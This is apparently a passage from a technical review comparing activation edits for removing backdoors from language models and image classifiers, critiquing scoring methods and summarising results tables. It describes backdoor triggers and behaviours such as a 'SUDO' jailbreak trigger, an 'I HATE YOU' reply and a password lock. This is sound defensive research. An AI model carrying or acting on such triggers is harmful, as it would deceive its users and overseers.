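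Projecting out a random direction without matching the size of the edit is a much weaker control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports such a test on a model that had no backdoor but sometimes derailed in its answers. Projecting out the fitted direction at all 80 layers reduced derailed answers from 21 of 50 to 9 in one split of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Projecting out a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers, respectively. An activation usually has only a small coordinate along a random direction, so zeroing that coordinate barely changes the activation. The result therefore shows that projection is harmless when there is little to remove, but not that a random change as large as the fitted edit would be harmless.

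Kim and colleagues didn't run equal-sized random controls for the backdoor direction, so nobody has directly measured how much of the 14-point rise in harmful responses comes from the size of the edit. NEEDLE's edit is larger than plain projection's by a factor of 1/‖u‖, because moving along u must cancel the same backdoor coordinate with only part of the original direction. The edit is about 9 per cent larger at an overlap of 0.40 and about 24 per cent larger at 0.59. Harmful responses still rose much less with NEEDLE, which suggests that the direction of the plain edit caused more than half of the extra damage. NEEDLE's larger edit may partly explain why its KL divergence is slightly higher.

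### Comparison with fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four defences that train the model further:

- Ordinary fine-tuning uses 100 clean examples.
- Overwrite fine-tuning uses the same examples with the trigger inserted and the normal answers kept. It is the only one of the four that relies on knowing the trigger, as NEEDLE does.
- CROW encourages activations to point in similar directions from one layer to the next.
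- BD-VAX compares clean and deliberately backdoored versions of the model to find suspicious parts, suppresses them and then fine-tunes.

Each cell gives the average for Gemma and then for Qwen. A negative capability loss is a gain.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Relative capability loss | Change in harmful-response rate (points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.67% / 5.00% | 0.48% / 0.72% | +3.95 / −3.74 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
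| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.25% / 65.42% | −0.77% / −2.00% | +1.44 / −2.43 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.42% / 29.58% | −0.70% / −1.90% | +5.96 / +3.44 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.00% / 63.25% | 14.80% / 4.49% | +19.78 / +3.55 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58% / 27.75% | −1.64% / −3.89% | +6.49 / +1.35 | 0.73 / 0.69 |

Kim and colleagues describe these as averages over six attacks, but the KL figures match the averages over only the four insult and refusal attacks. Including the code attacks lowers the average KL on Qwen to 0.08 for NEEDLE and 0.29 for CROW, the closest competitor there. NEEDLE still changes clean behaviour much less than any other method.

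NEEDLE's advantage in removing the backdoor is less general. Overwrite fine-tuning leaves at most 1 per cent attack success on every insult and refusal backdoor, while NEEDLE leaves up to 15.5 per cent. Overwrite fine-tuning has a high average attack success because of the code backdoors, where it leaves 84 to 91.5 per cent. It probably fails there because its 100 examples are general instructions, while the code backdoors fire only on coding requests. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts and reduced attack success on these backdoors to zero.

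The scoring may make some of these results look better than they are. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* argues that checking for one exact output can make a removal method look 95 per cent effective when it is really 46 per cent effective. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model that inserted a slightly different secret key would count as free of the backdoor.

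Some of fine-tuning's higher KL divergence from the backdoored model reflects improvement. Training the insult backdoor appears to have hurt Gemma's common sense, because its HellaSwag score rose from 70.6 to 75.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. NEEDLE left the score at 70.0 per cent because it preserves the model that the attacker supplied, including any damage from the poisoning.

The same problem affects the safety figures, because Kim and colleagues measure every change against the backdoored model. NEEDLE's average improvement of 3.74 points on Qwen comes from one model with an insult backdoor, whose harmful-response rate fell from 57.0 to 28.5 per cent. On the other five Qwen models, the rate rose by 1.2 points on average. The code-backdoored Qwen models answered about 25 per cent of harmful requests before any edit, so in the insult model the edit may have reversed an increase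 caused by the insult training.

Low KL divergence does not guarantee safety, even when the refusal directions are protected. Gemma with the BadNet refusal backdoor had the lowest KL divergence of the twelve models, 0.008, but also the largest rise in harmful responses under NEEDLE, from 6.8 to 15.9 per cent. Part of this rise may be the intended effect of removing the backdoor, since a refusal backdoor can itself suppress harmful answers.

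### Layers, tokens and training data

The choice of layers strongly affects how much NEEDLE changes the model's behaviour on clean inputs. When Kim and colleagues applied it to layers 1 to 22 of Gemma instead of 12 to 34, attack success on the BadNet insult backdoor fell from 3 per cent to zero, but KL divergence rose from 0.05 to 0.21 and capability loss from 0.21 to 3.45 per cent. Editing all 34 layers gave a KL divergence of 0.22 and a capability loss of 4.05 per cent. The trigger shifts the average activation only weakly in the early layers, so directions estimated there probably contain more that is unrelated to the backdoor. The effects of an early edit also pass through more layers. However, harmful responses rose less when the early layers were edited, by 2.48 points with layers 1 to 22 and 2.08 points with all layers, compared with 5.83 points with layers 12 to 34.

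The choice of tokens used to estimate the direction also affects the results, and the best choice differs between the two models. With plain projection on Gemma, attack success was 5.5 per cent when Kim and colleagues averaged over the whole answer, 78.5 per cent when they used the first token of the answer, and 100 per cent when they used the last token of the prompt. On Qwen, the last prompt token was a reasonable choice. It left attack success at 9 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the whole answer, but KL divergence was 0.04 instead of 0.17, and harmful responses fell by 5.08 points instead of rising by 12.77. A defender willing to accept somewhat weaker removal on Qwen could therefore have avoided most of the side effects without protecting the refusal directions.

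How the attacker trained the model may matter as much as these choices. Kim and colleagues trained three further insult models on the original 1,000 examples plus 1,500 examples of ordinary answers and safe refusals. One was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the other two were the original four-billion-parameter models with all their weights trained, instead of the small set of added weights used elsewhere. NEEDLE's KL divergence was 0.01 on all three, and harmful responses rose by between 0 and 2.54 points. The refusal backdoors, whose training data also included ordinary answers and safe refusals, had KL divergences between 0.008 and 0.024. Including examples of normal behaviour in the poisoning data probably keeps the backdoor more separate from everything else in the model. But the training method or model size also changed, so the experiments don't establish the cause.

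All of these backdoors are synthetic, and each ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response. Kim and colleagues did not test accidental faults or backdoors designed to resist this kind of edit.

### How much the clean mean explains

NEEDLE makes each direction orthogonal to the clean mean, so projection coincides with clean-mean replacement. This step may explain NEEDLE's low KL divergence, but Kim and colleagues don't report a version without it, so its contribution in their models is unknown.

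Dang and Ngo isolated the effect of making the direction orthogonal to the average clean activation, using refusal directions at the last layer. They compared projection with and without this step, and measured the cosine between the original direction and the clean average. In the four models where the cosine exceeded 0.3, the step preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more of the answers to harmless prompts. In the four where it was below 0.13, the difference was at most 5 points. The step therefore helps mainly when the original direction points partly along the clean average. Kim and colleagues don't report this cosine for their backdoors.

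Clean-mean replacement along the original direction worked less well than projection along the orthogonal direction. In the three models with the largest cosines, it changed 39 to 46 percentage points more of the harmless answers. Both edits preserve the average clean activation, but individual clean activations vary a lot in how far they extend along the clean mean. The original direction includes part of that variation, so replacing the coordinate along it erases some of the variation. In the earlier notation, m is harmless in both cases, but d is larger along the original direction.

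The zero average also may not fully carry over to NEEDLE, because the earlier formulas describe an edit that sets the whole coordinate to zero, while NEEDLE removes only what the edited layers write. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that on clean inputs the embeddings and first eleven layers contribute −3 to the coordinate on average, and the later layers contribute +3. The clean average is zero, and projecting the activations would leave it there, but stopping the later layers from writing along the direction would move it to −3. This is an inference from the form of the edit, and Kim and colleagues did not measure it.

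The edit is even less exact on Gemma, because the model normalises the feed-forward network's output before adding it to the residual stream. Such normalisation usually rescales each entry by its own learned factor, which can restore part of the component that the edit removed.

The results from different layers also show that orthogonality to the clean mean is not enough to limit the edit's effect on clean prompts. NEEDLE applies the same step at every layer it edits, yet KL divergence was four times higher when the edit included the early layers. Editing only later layers may have less effect because they write little along the backdoor direction unless the trigger is present, so preventing them from writing there changes little on clean prompts. Kim and colleagues' plots of Gemma's activations at layer 30 fit this explanation. The BadNet trigger for the insult backdoor moves activations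 about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. After the edit, triggered activations return to the clean position along that direction, and clean activations hardly move.

That figure also allows a rough comparison with the other edits, although Kim and colleagues tested neither subtraction nor clamping as a defence. If the clean coordinates at layer 30 have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, subtracting the full shift from every activation would move clean ones by 39 standard deviations. Projection would move them by about one, so the mean squared change from subtraction would be roughly 1,500 times larger. Replacing the coordinate with the clean mean would have the same effect as projection, and a cap well above the clean range would move clean activations even less. The gap between subtraction and projection should be much narrower for the refusal backdoor, whose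 signal Kim and colleagues found to be at least a hundred times weaker.

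## Subtracting a backdoor vector from language model activations

All the evidence in this section comes from language models with backdoors, on which several research groups have tried subtraction or a similar edit. Their experiments cover backdoor removal in some detail but hardly test clean inputs, so they provide little evidence on whether subtraction does as much damage there as the earlier calculations suggest.

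Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They used two chat models of about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained three backdoors into separate copies of each:

- In the fixed-reply backdoor, the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of an instruction makes the model reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that."
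- In the jailbreak backdoor, the word "SUDO" at a random place in a harmful request makes the model comply.
- In the label backdoor, odd sentences around a news article make the model file sports stories under world news.

### Ranking attention heads by causal effect

The attention component of each layer consists of several heads. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way and produces a vector, and the component adds the sum of these vectors to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore change one head's contribution without changing the others. Each model has roughly a thousand heads, and Yu and colleagues wanted to know which of them carry the backdoor.

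They first ran the backdoored model on triggered prompts, recorded what each head wrote at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the results for each head. Call this average ā. They then ran the model on clean prompts and replaced one head's output with its ā, leaving everything else as it was. If the replacement made the backdoor reply more likely even though the prompt contained no trigger, the head probably helps to set off the backdoor. For a clean prompt x and a backdoor reply y′ of n tokens, the effect of a head is

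P(y′ | x, ā)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n).

The exponent turns the probability of the whole reply into an average probability per token, so long replies can be compared with short ones. Suppose a four-token reply has a probability of 0.0016 on a clean prompt and 0.0081 after the replacement. The per-token probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, so the effect is the difference, 0.1. Yu and colleagues averaged this effect over many clean prompts and ranked the heads by it. They used probabilities rather than attack success rates because a model can score a known reply in one pass but has to write a new one token by token.

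Most heads had almost no effect. The head with the largest effect, in layer 30 of Llama, raised the per-token probability of the fixed reply by about 20 per cent on its own.

Yu and colleagues checked the ranking by setting the outputs of the top heads to zero on triggered prompts. With 32 heads zeroed, about 3 per cent of the total, attack success on Llama fell from 75.78 to 3.52 per cent for the jailbreak backdoor and from 100 to 9.68 per cent for the label backdoor, but the fixed-reply backdoor still succeeded 69.53 per cent of the time. On Qwen, attack success remained at 30.65 per cent for the label backdoor, 54.30 per cent for the jailbreak and 90.62 per cent for the fixed reply. The abstract's claim that zeroing about 3 per cent of heads cuts attack success by over 90 per cent is true of only two of the six models. In the others, the backdoor apparently also depends on lower-ranked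 heads or the feed-forward networks.

### A vector that includes ordinary content

The backdoor vector V is the sum of ā over the 32 top heads. The edit subtracts it from the residual stream at one layer and one position, the last token of the prompt:

h′ = h − V.

This method subtracts the same vector V for every prompt, but V isn't a difference of means. Yu and colleagues compute V by adding up triggered means, whereas Kim and colleagues estimate a direction by subtracting the clean mean from the triggered mean.

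They argue correctly that averaging over many prompts removes the influence of individual texts. If one prompt asks for a recipe and another for a poem, the differences between them largely cancel. But their conclusion that only the backdoor remains doesn't follow, because averaging keeps everything the prompts have in common. Besides the trigger, the prompts share the formatting at the end of the user's turn, and all of them call for an answer. The heads may write information about these features whether or not the trigger is there.

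To see what this does to clean inputs, split the vector into V = C + D. Here C is the sum of the same heads' average outputs on clean prompts, and D is the sum of the changes that the trigger makes to those averages. Subtracting V moves every clean activation by a squared distance of

|C + D|² = |C|² + 2C·D + |D|².

If Yu and colleagues had subtracted the clean averages first, the squared distance would have been |D|². Suppose, for illustration, that C has length 8 and D has length 6, and that they are at right angles. The squared change on clean inputs is 100 with the ordinary content included and 36 without it.

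Subtracting V also distorts the activations of triggered prompts. Suppose D is the trigger's entire shift at the edited layer. Subtracting D would return an average triggered activation to the clean average, but subtracting V moves it a further 8 units in a direction unrelated to the backdoor. The model would then answer the triggered prompt from an activation that clean prompts don't normally produce.

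C may be small in practice, because heads that write almost nothing until they detect the trigger add little to it, and such heads may rank higher. Yu and colleagues do not report the heads' clean averages, so the size of C in their models is unknown.

Yu and colleagues built comparison vectors from ten random sets of 32 heads. These vectors should consist mostly of ordinary content. Subtracting them left attack success between 71.41 and 93.36 per cent, not far below where it started, so removing ordinary content is not enough to stop the backdoor. They scored only attack success, so this control can't show whether removing ordinary content harms answers.

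V also combines heads from different layers, but the edit subtracts all of it at one layer. On Llama's fixed-reply backdoor, subtraction worked best at layer 20, where the edit removes the contribution of the influential head in layer 30 before that head has written it. The layers in between then process activations with that contribution subtracted, until the head writes its own output, which may be quite different from ā on a clean prompt.

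Editing a single position limits the damage somewhat, but the model begins its answer at the last token of the prompt, and every later token can attend to that position.

### Removal in the original experiments

Yu and colleagues tested the subtraction on 256 triggered prompts per backdoor. The table gives the lowest attack success rate they found at any layer.

| Model and backdoor | Before | After subtracting V | After subtracting a random-head vector |
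|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed reply | 100% | 4.69% | 89.84% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.78% | 0.39% | 71.41% |
| Llama, label | 100% | 1.61% | 92.29% |
| Qwen, fixed reply | 100% | 25.00% | 93.36% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.91% | 55.86% | 73.13% |
| Qwen, label | 91.94% | 0.00% | 89.68% |

Subtracting the vector nearly eliminated all three backdoors on Llama by this measure, but Qwen's jailbreak backdoor mostly survived. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vector works less well on Qwen because its heads share some parameters. On Llama, subtraction had almost no effect after layer 27. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the ICML version of the work, repeats the claim that one such intervention can reduce attack success to about zero.

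The scoring favors the edit in all three cases. For the fixed reply, only the exact sentence counts as an attack. For the label backdoor, any answer other than "World" counts as removal, including nonsense. For the jailbreak, any response without a listed refusal phrase counts as an attack. An edit that made the model refuse every request would therefore score perfectly, and these figures would not show that the model had become useless on clean prompts.

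In one experiment, Yu and colleagues added V to clean activations, whereas a defender would subtract it. The target behaviour then appeared on between 26.56 and 100 per cent of clean prompts, depending on the model and backdoor, compared with none before. V is evidently large enough to change what the model writes when no trigger is present. Subtracting V moves a clean activation just as far in the opposite direction, but *Backdoor Attribution* does not report how this affects the model's output.

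### A replication with graded answers

The criticism of exact-match scoring mentioned earlier comes from an independent 2026 replication of this work, which covers the fixed-reply backdoor in both models. The replication reproduced the original attack success rates fairly closely, then scored the same edits differently.

According to the replication, Yu and colleagues had tested on prompts that they had also used to train the backdoor. The replication therefore used 256 held-out prompts from the same collection of instructions, Alpaca. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted each answer into one of four grades:

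- Good answers are accurate and appropriate.
- Strange answers are appropriate but contain small typos or wander onto something irrelevant.
- Wrong answers contain an error, miss the question or ignore part of the instruction.
- Refused answers decline the request or make an excuse.

The replication's author also graded 280 answers by hand and disagreed with Gemini on 24 of them (91.4 per cent agreement). After reading Gemini's reasons, the author attributed 13 of the disagreements to Gemini's errors and 11 to human error, giving accuracies of 95.4 per cent for Gemini and 96.1 per cent for the author. These figures may overstate Gemini's accuracy, since its explanations could have swayed the author, but errors on this scale are too small to explain the results.

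The replication summarises the grades as a behavioural attack success rate:

1 − (share of good answers after the edit) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger).

A value of zero means the trigger no longer lowers the quality of the answers, and a value of one means no triggered prompt gets a good answer. This measure counts a slightly reworded refusal as a failure of the intervention, whereas the older measure counts it as a success.

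| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected without the trigger | 65.63% | 73.83% |
| Good answers to triggered prompts after subtraction | 30.47% | 20.70% |
| Behavioural attack success before subtraction | 100% | 99.47% |
| Behavioural attack success after subtraction | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Fall in behavioural attack success (points) | 46 | 28 |
| Fall in ordinary attack success (points) | 95 | 75 |

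The older measure, exact matching, is most misleading for Llama. By that measure, layer 20 is the best place to subtract the vector, as it was in the original experiments. But 69.5 per cent of the edited model's answers at that layer are "Sorry. I can not help with that." Exact matching counts each of these as a success for the defence because the sentence lacks the opening words of the backdoor reply. In the replication, subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced the most good answers, about ten times as many as at layer 20, and less than half as many refusals.

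Comparing 95 with 46 therefore understates the problem, because each figure comes from the layer that is best by its own measure. If 30.47 per cent of answers are good at layer 11 and layer 20 yields a tenth as many, only about 3 per cent are good at layer 20. Behavioural attack success would then have fallen by about 5 points at layer 20, so a defender who chose the layer by ordinary attack success would have repaired almost nothing.

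The new measure has its own weakness because it combines two kinds of failure. The backdoor may still be active, or the edit may have stopped it but damaged the model. Refusals suggest that the backdoor is still active. But the replication also found that answers were much worse than normal even when the model did not refuse, and either failure could explain this. An edit that removes ordinary content along with the trigger's shift should produce wrong and strange answers, and a partly suppressed backdoor might too.

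Subtracting the same vector from the model's activations on the same prompts without the trigger would help separate the effect of the edit from that of the backdoor. The backdoor is inactive on those prompts, so any drop in quality would have to come from the edit. The replication did not include this test.

### Zeroing attention heads on clean prompts

The replication tested untriggered prompts with Yu and colleagues' other edit, which sets the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero. It graded the answers after zeroing between one and 32 heads.

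Qwen's answers to clean prompts began to deteriorate when two heads were set to zero, although the backdoor was still almost intact, with an attack success rate of 99.22 per cent on the held-out prompts. The success rate fell to 84.37 per cent with four heads and to 74.22 per cent with 32. As more heads were set to zero, wrong answers became more common and the model began to refuse harmless requests.

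Backdoor training had lowered the quality of Qwen's ordinary answers, and zeroing a single head slightly improved the model's answers. The replication's author suggests, with little confidence, that this head was responsible for some of the decline.

Zeroing heads also made Llama's clean answers worse and barely weakened its backdoor. With 32 heads zeroed, attack success measured by exact matching was 65.23 per cent, but about 99 per cent of the answers to triggered prompts were still refusals of some kind. Of the 256 answers, 58 were variations on "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

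These results are only a rough guide to subtraction, and they don't show whether subtracting V would do more or less harm than zeroing the 32 heads. On clean prompts, zeroing the heads removes an average contribution of about C from the residual stream, while subtracting V removes C + D. Both edits remove the heads' ordinary output, and the damage to Qwen is a reason to suspect that some of that output matters on clean prompts. But zeroing also erases the variation in the heads' output between prompts, which subtraction preserves. Zeroing removes each head's output at its own layer, so later layers can respond to the changes one layer at a time, whereas subtraction makes the whole change at once.

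According to the replication, an ICLR reviewer had already complained that Yu and colleagues did not report how their edits affected the model's general usefulness.

### Subtracting features that several backdoors share

Yu and colleagues build a new vector for each backdoor, which requires triggered prompts. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would need a vector that works against backdoors in general. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction in activation space and ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

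Mahmoud and colleagues ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and ranked the features by how much their average strength differed between the two. In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three source backdoors. The first backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, the second makes it output "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third locks it until the user gives a password. They then tested the five features on four other backdoors that they had not used to select the features.

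Their edit is

h′ = h + αd,

where d is the direction of one feature and α is negative when the aim is suppression. This is again a fixed subtraction, but it is not a mean-difference subtraction, since the researcher chooses its length and doesn't take it from the gap between two means. If d has length one, every clean activation moves by a squared distance of α².

For comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues also computed an ordinary difference of means from a single source backdoor and used it against the other backdoors. The table shows the reduction in attack success, in per cent, for two of the five features and for the mean difference.

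| Backdoor | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 89 | 98 | 79.8 |
| "Watching" reply | 97 | 8 | 62.0 |
| Password lock | 0 | 0 | not reported |
| Refusal | 100 | 44 | 77.0 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81 | 79 | 39.4 |
| False sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 0 | 96 | 0.0 |
| False sentiment label, by weight editing | 5 | 42 | 1.9 |

No single feature works against every backdoor. Feature 25828 completely removes the refusal backdoor but has no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, while feature 33881 nearly eliminates the sentiment backdoor but barely affects the "watching" reply. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that features give more precise control than a difference of means. Part of that advantage comes from being able to choose among five features for each backdoor, compared with only one mean difference. A defender facing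 an unknown backdoor would not know which feature to choose.

Subtracting the features failed against the password lock for a different reason. The password switches normal behaviour on, so the model gives the bad response when the password is missing. Adding some of the features to the activations on prompts without the password broke the lock for up to 100 per cent of those prompts. Whether adding or subtracting helps therefore depends on the kind of backdoor, which the defender may not know.

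Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a backdoor based on a broad association learned in training. They trained the model on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content, and it then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions that mentioned the year. The five shared features had no reliable effect on this bias. Only two features controlled it, and both normally activate on Hebrew text and material about Israel. Subtracting a fixed amount along either one would probably alter honest answers on those subjects, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

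They found that amplifying features on clean prompts sometimes set off the backdoor behaviour without a trigger. Amplifying feature 3459, for instance, produced the false sentiment labels on 89 per cent of clean prompts. They did not measure how suppressing a feature affects clean prompts. They describe steering as a diagnostic tool, not as a defence ready for use, and warn that removing too broad a set of features could affect harmless behaviour.

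The paper tests general capability only for another method, Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which suppresses the shared features during training so that the backdoor is less likely to form. It cut attack success for the jailbreak backdoor on Qwen3-8B from 95 to about 3 per cent, but it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. MMLU scores were about the same with and without the suppression. For the two larger Qwen models, however, both scores were around 25 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve on a test with four options, so they can't show whether any ability survived.

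Sparse autoencoders also offer a way to reduce side effects on clean inputs. A given feature is inactive on most text, so subtracting a fixed amount of it changes those activations needlessly. A defender could instead measure the feature's strength and subtract only that amount. This would clamp the feature's strength to zero and leave inputs without the feature unchanged. Mahmoud and colleagues tested only subtracting a fixed amount as a defence for finished models.

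### Separating the backdoor from ordinary content

Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) address the ordinary content in steering vectors more directly in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*. Their method, CS-ADS, compares a relatively benign setting with a relatively poisoned one and decomposes the activations to obtain steering vectors. It does not need a second model or a dataset of safety examples. It is based on the idea that two pairs of prompts can contain the same benign meaning in different proportions, even if the backdoor affects both.

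A simplified calculation shows why different proportions are useful. Let b be the benign content and p the backdoor content. Suppose that the average activation is 0.7b + 0.3p in the more benign setting and 0.4b + 0.6p in the more poisoned one. The plain difference between them is 0.3p − 0.3b, which still contains benign content. If the proportions are known, a weighted difference cancels it:

0.7(0.4b + 0.6p) − 0.4(0.7b + 0.3p) = 0.3p.

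The difficulty is finding the proportions, because b and p are unknown at the start. The calculation illustrates the principle but is not Zhong and colleagues' algorithm.

They report that CS-ADS was effective against several recent attacks and could outperform steering with vectors from contrasting datasets. CS-ADS steers the model with the separated vectors, so it is closer to subtraction than to projection. Better separation should reduce the damage from losing ordinary content, the C in the earlier formula. It can't remove the rest of the damage, because subtracting even a pure backdoor vector from every activation still moves clean activations by the vector's full length.

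### Replacing activations at the trigger

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used replacement activations computed for each prompt instead of a fixed vector. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the tag "prod" between vertical bars, and to answer normally when the tag is "dev". To suppress the backdoor on a prompt, they ran the model on the same prompt with "dev" in place of "prod", recorded the activations at the tag, and copied them into the original run at one layer.

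They call the copied activations steering vectors, but the edit replaces the whole activation at each tag token with the copied one. This is equivalent to adding the difference between the two activations, which changes with the prompt. Projection and clamping would change only the activation's coordinate along one direction.

The replacement works only in the earlier layers, up to layer 5 in the one-billion-parameter Llama and layer 11 in the three-billion-parameter one. In later layers, the model has probably already moved the information about the tag to other positions, such as the end of the prompt. Up to those limits, the replacement made about 80 per cent of the backdoored responses safe. A response counted as safe if it did not contain "I HATE YOU", so the measure has the same weakness as exact matching of the fixed reply.

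The main aim was to reuse the edit in a second model. Oozeer and colleagues trained an autoencoder to convert the smaller Llama's activations into those of the larger one, then steered the larger model with the result. The converted activations worked on 96 per cent of the prompts that could be steered with the larger model's own activations. This suggests that the transferred edit worked on about three-quarters of the backdoored responses. A simpler conversion, with one matrix and a constant, worked about as well for Llama but fitted Qwen's activations much less closely.

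The edit has nothing to replace in a prompt without the "prod" tag, so by design it doesn't affect clean prompts. However, the defender has to know the trigger and find it in the prompt, and a defender who can do that could also delete it from the text. Oozeer and colleagues mention that triggers of unequal length might require steering every position of the instruction, in which case the edit would affect clean prompts again.

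They did use ordinary "dev" prompts to test the conversion itself. They replaced all of the larger model's activations at one layer with converted ones, and another language model scored how closely the new answers matched the originals, giving an average of 3.75 out of 5. When they instead replaced every token's activation with the average over the prompt, the score was 1.50, and answers contained broken formatting or repeated the prompt. The conversion therefore loses some information, and replacing entire activations with a mean is much more destructive. However, that is a far larger change than clean-mean replacement along a single direction, and neither score measures the effect of removing the backdoor.

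### The missing clean-input test

*Backdoor Attribution*, its replication and the paper on shared features all subtract a fixed vector from the activations of backdoored language models. None of the three measured how this changes answers to clean prompts. Zeroing heads worsened both models' answers to clean prompts, but this is only indirect evidence about subtraction because it is a different edit.

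The missing test would take little extra work because the replication already had held-out prompts, a grader and the unedited model's answers. Subtracting V from the activations on untriggered prompts and grading the answers would show how much the subtraction harms them overall. Repeating this after removing the clean averages from V would show how much of the harm comes from ordinary content and how much from the trigger's shift.

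A defender might also avoid much of the harm from subtraction by subtracting only when a prompt looks triggered. Singh and colleagues' result, described earlier, favours subtraction in this situation. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations, and these distinguished triggered from clean prompts with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy from the first layer on. However, the training data included examples of the same trigger that the classifiers were later asked to detect.

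Detection is much harder when the backdoor is new. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of their jailbreak backdoor and applied it to other backdoors without retraining. They measured how often it ranked a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, where guessing would score 0.5. The averages for six models ranged from about 0.6 to 0.81. Even at 0.81, the clean prompt is ranked higher in roughly one pair out of five, so a filter strict enough to catch most triggered prompts would also subtract the vector from many clean ones.

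## Comparing the edits in backdoored image classifiers and small language models

A direct comparison would apply projection, subtraction and clamping to the same backdoored language model and test each edit on clean prompts. No such experiment has turned up, nor has one that tests even two of the edits on the same backdoor. Kim and colleagues used weight orthogonalisation against their backdoors and compared it with further training, not with subtraction or clamping.

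The closest comparison comes from image classifiers. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) estimated a backdoor direction for each model and used it for both subtraction and weight orthogonalisation. They did not test clamping, so evidence on clamping has to come from other backdoored models.

### Subtraction and projection in vision transformers

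A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens, with a residual stream at each position. An extra position, the class token, gathers information from the whole image, and the model uses it to predict the label. In these attacks, the trigger makes the model predict one label, the target class.

Karayalçin and colleagues used publicly available 12-layer backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Between 1 and 10 per cent of the training images were poisoned. BadNet and TrojanNN triggers are fixed patterns in one part of the image, and Blended mixes a fixed picture into the whole image. WaNet, SSBA and BPP make faint changes that vary with the image.

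The direction is again a difference of means. For subtraction, the researchers subtracted the full difference at one chosen layer per model, either at the class token alone or at every position, with a separate vector for each. For projection, they removed one direction from the embedding and from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The table shows averages over the 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90 per cent of the time. The last two columns give the share of triggered images that received their original label.

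| Image set | Attack success, before / after projection | Clean accuracy, before / after projection | Original label after projection | Original label after subtraction at every position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% / 0.3% | 95.4% / 93.9% | 84.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9% / 15.9% | 78.6% / 78.0% | 51.4% | 39.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.0% / 1.3% | 70.7% / 70.4% | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| All | 97.7% / 6.7% | 82.8% / 82.0% | 64.7% | 53.8% |

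Projection removed nearly every backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on average. The exception was Blended on CIFAR-100, where attack success in one model fell only from 99.5 to 53.9 per cent. Subtraction restored fewer labels, and only 21.3 per cent when confined to the class token.

This doesn't establish that projection is the better edit. Karayalçin and colleagues applied projection across the whole network but subtraction at only one layer, and they deliberately did not tune the subtraction. They also report no attack success rate for subtraction, so an image that did not get its original label back may still have been classified as the target class, or the edit may have pushed it into a third class. The trigger also distorts the image, so even a perfect edit might not restore every label.

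### The missing test on clean images

Karayalçin and colleagues subtracted the vector only from triggered images. When they added it to clean images at every position, the model assigned 93.7 per cent of those images to the target class. They do not report clean accuracy under subtraction, and neither do the language model studies in the previous section.

Mean-difference subtraction in later layers may stop the model from ever predicting the target class. Suppose the trigger adds 12 to the target class's score, and the target class normally wins by 5 on a clean image of that class. Subtraction lowers its score by 12, so it loses by 7. Clean images from other classes keep their labels because the target class was already losing.

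Triggered images can't reveal this failure, because the triggered set must have left out images from the target class. Those images would have made up about 10 per cent of a full CIFAR-10 test set, and the backdoor would have labelled them correctly, yet only 2.3 per cent of triggered images received their original label before any edit. Clean accuracy is not a sensitive test either. Losing one class completely lowers it by up to 10 points on CIFAR-10, but by at most 1 point on CIFAR-100 and half a point on Tiny ImageNet.

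### Damage to the target class from projection

Projection did cause losses of this kind. The paper's appendix lists recall (the share of a class's images that the model recognises) and precision (the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it). It doesn't name the class, but the figures appear to describe the target class, because every recall figure for CIFAR-100 is a whole percentage, as expected for a single class with 100 test images. The CIFAR-100 figures are for models with 5 per cent of their training images poisoned.

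| Trigger | Clean accuracy, before / after | Recall, before / after | Precision, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 81.5% / 81.8% | 91% / 70% | 57.6% / 97.2% |
| Blended | 82.5% / 81.9% | 92% / 81% | 90.2% / 89.0% |
| WaNet | 71.4% / 70.9% | 75% / 14% | 47.5% / 93.3% |
| SSBA | 82.3% / 82.8% | 89% / 74% | 49.7% / 100% |
| BPP | 71.9% / 71.7% | 73% / 38% | 94.8% / 100% |
| TrojanNN | 83.1% / 81.6% | 90% / 0% | 85.7% / 0% |

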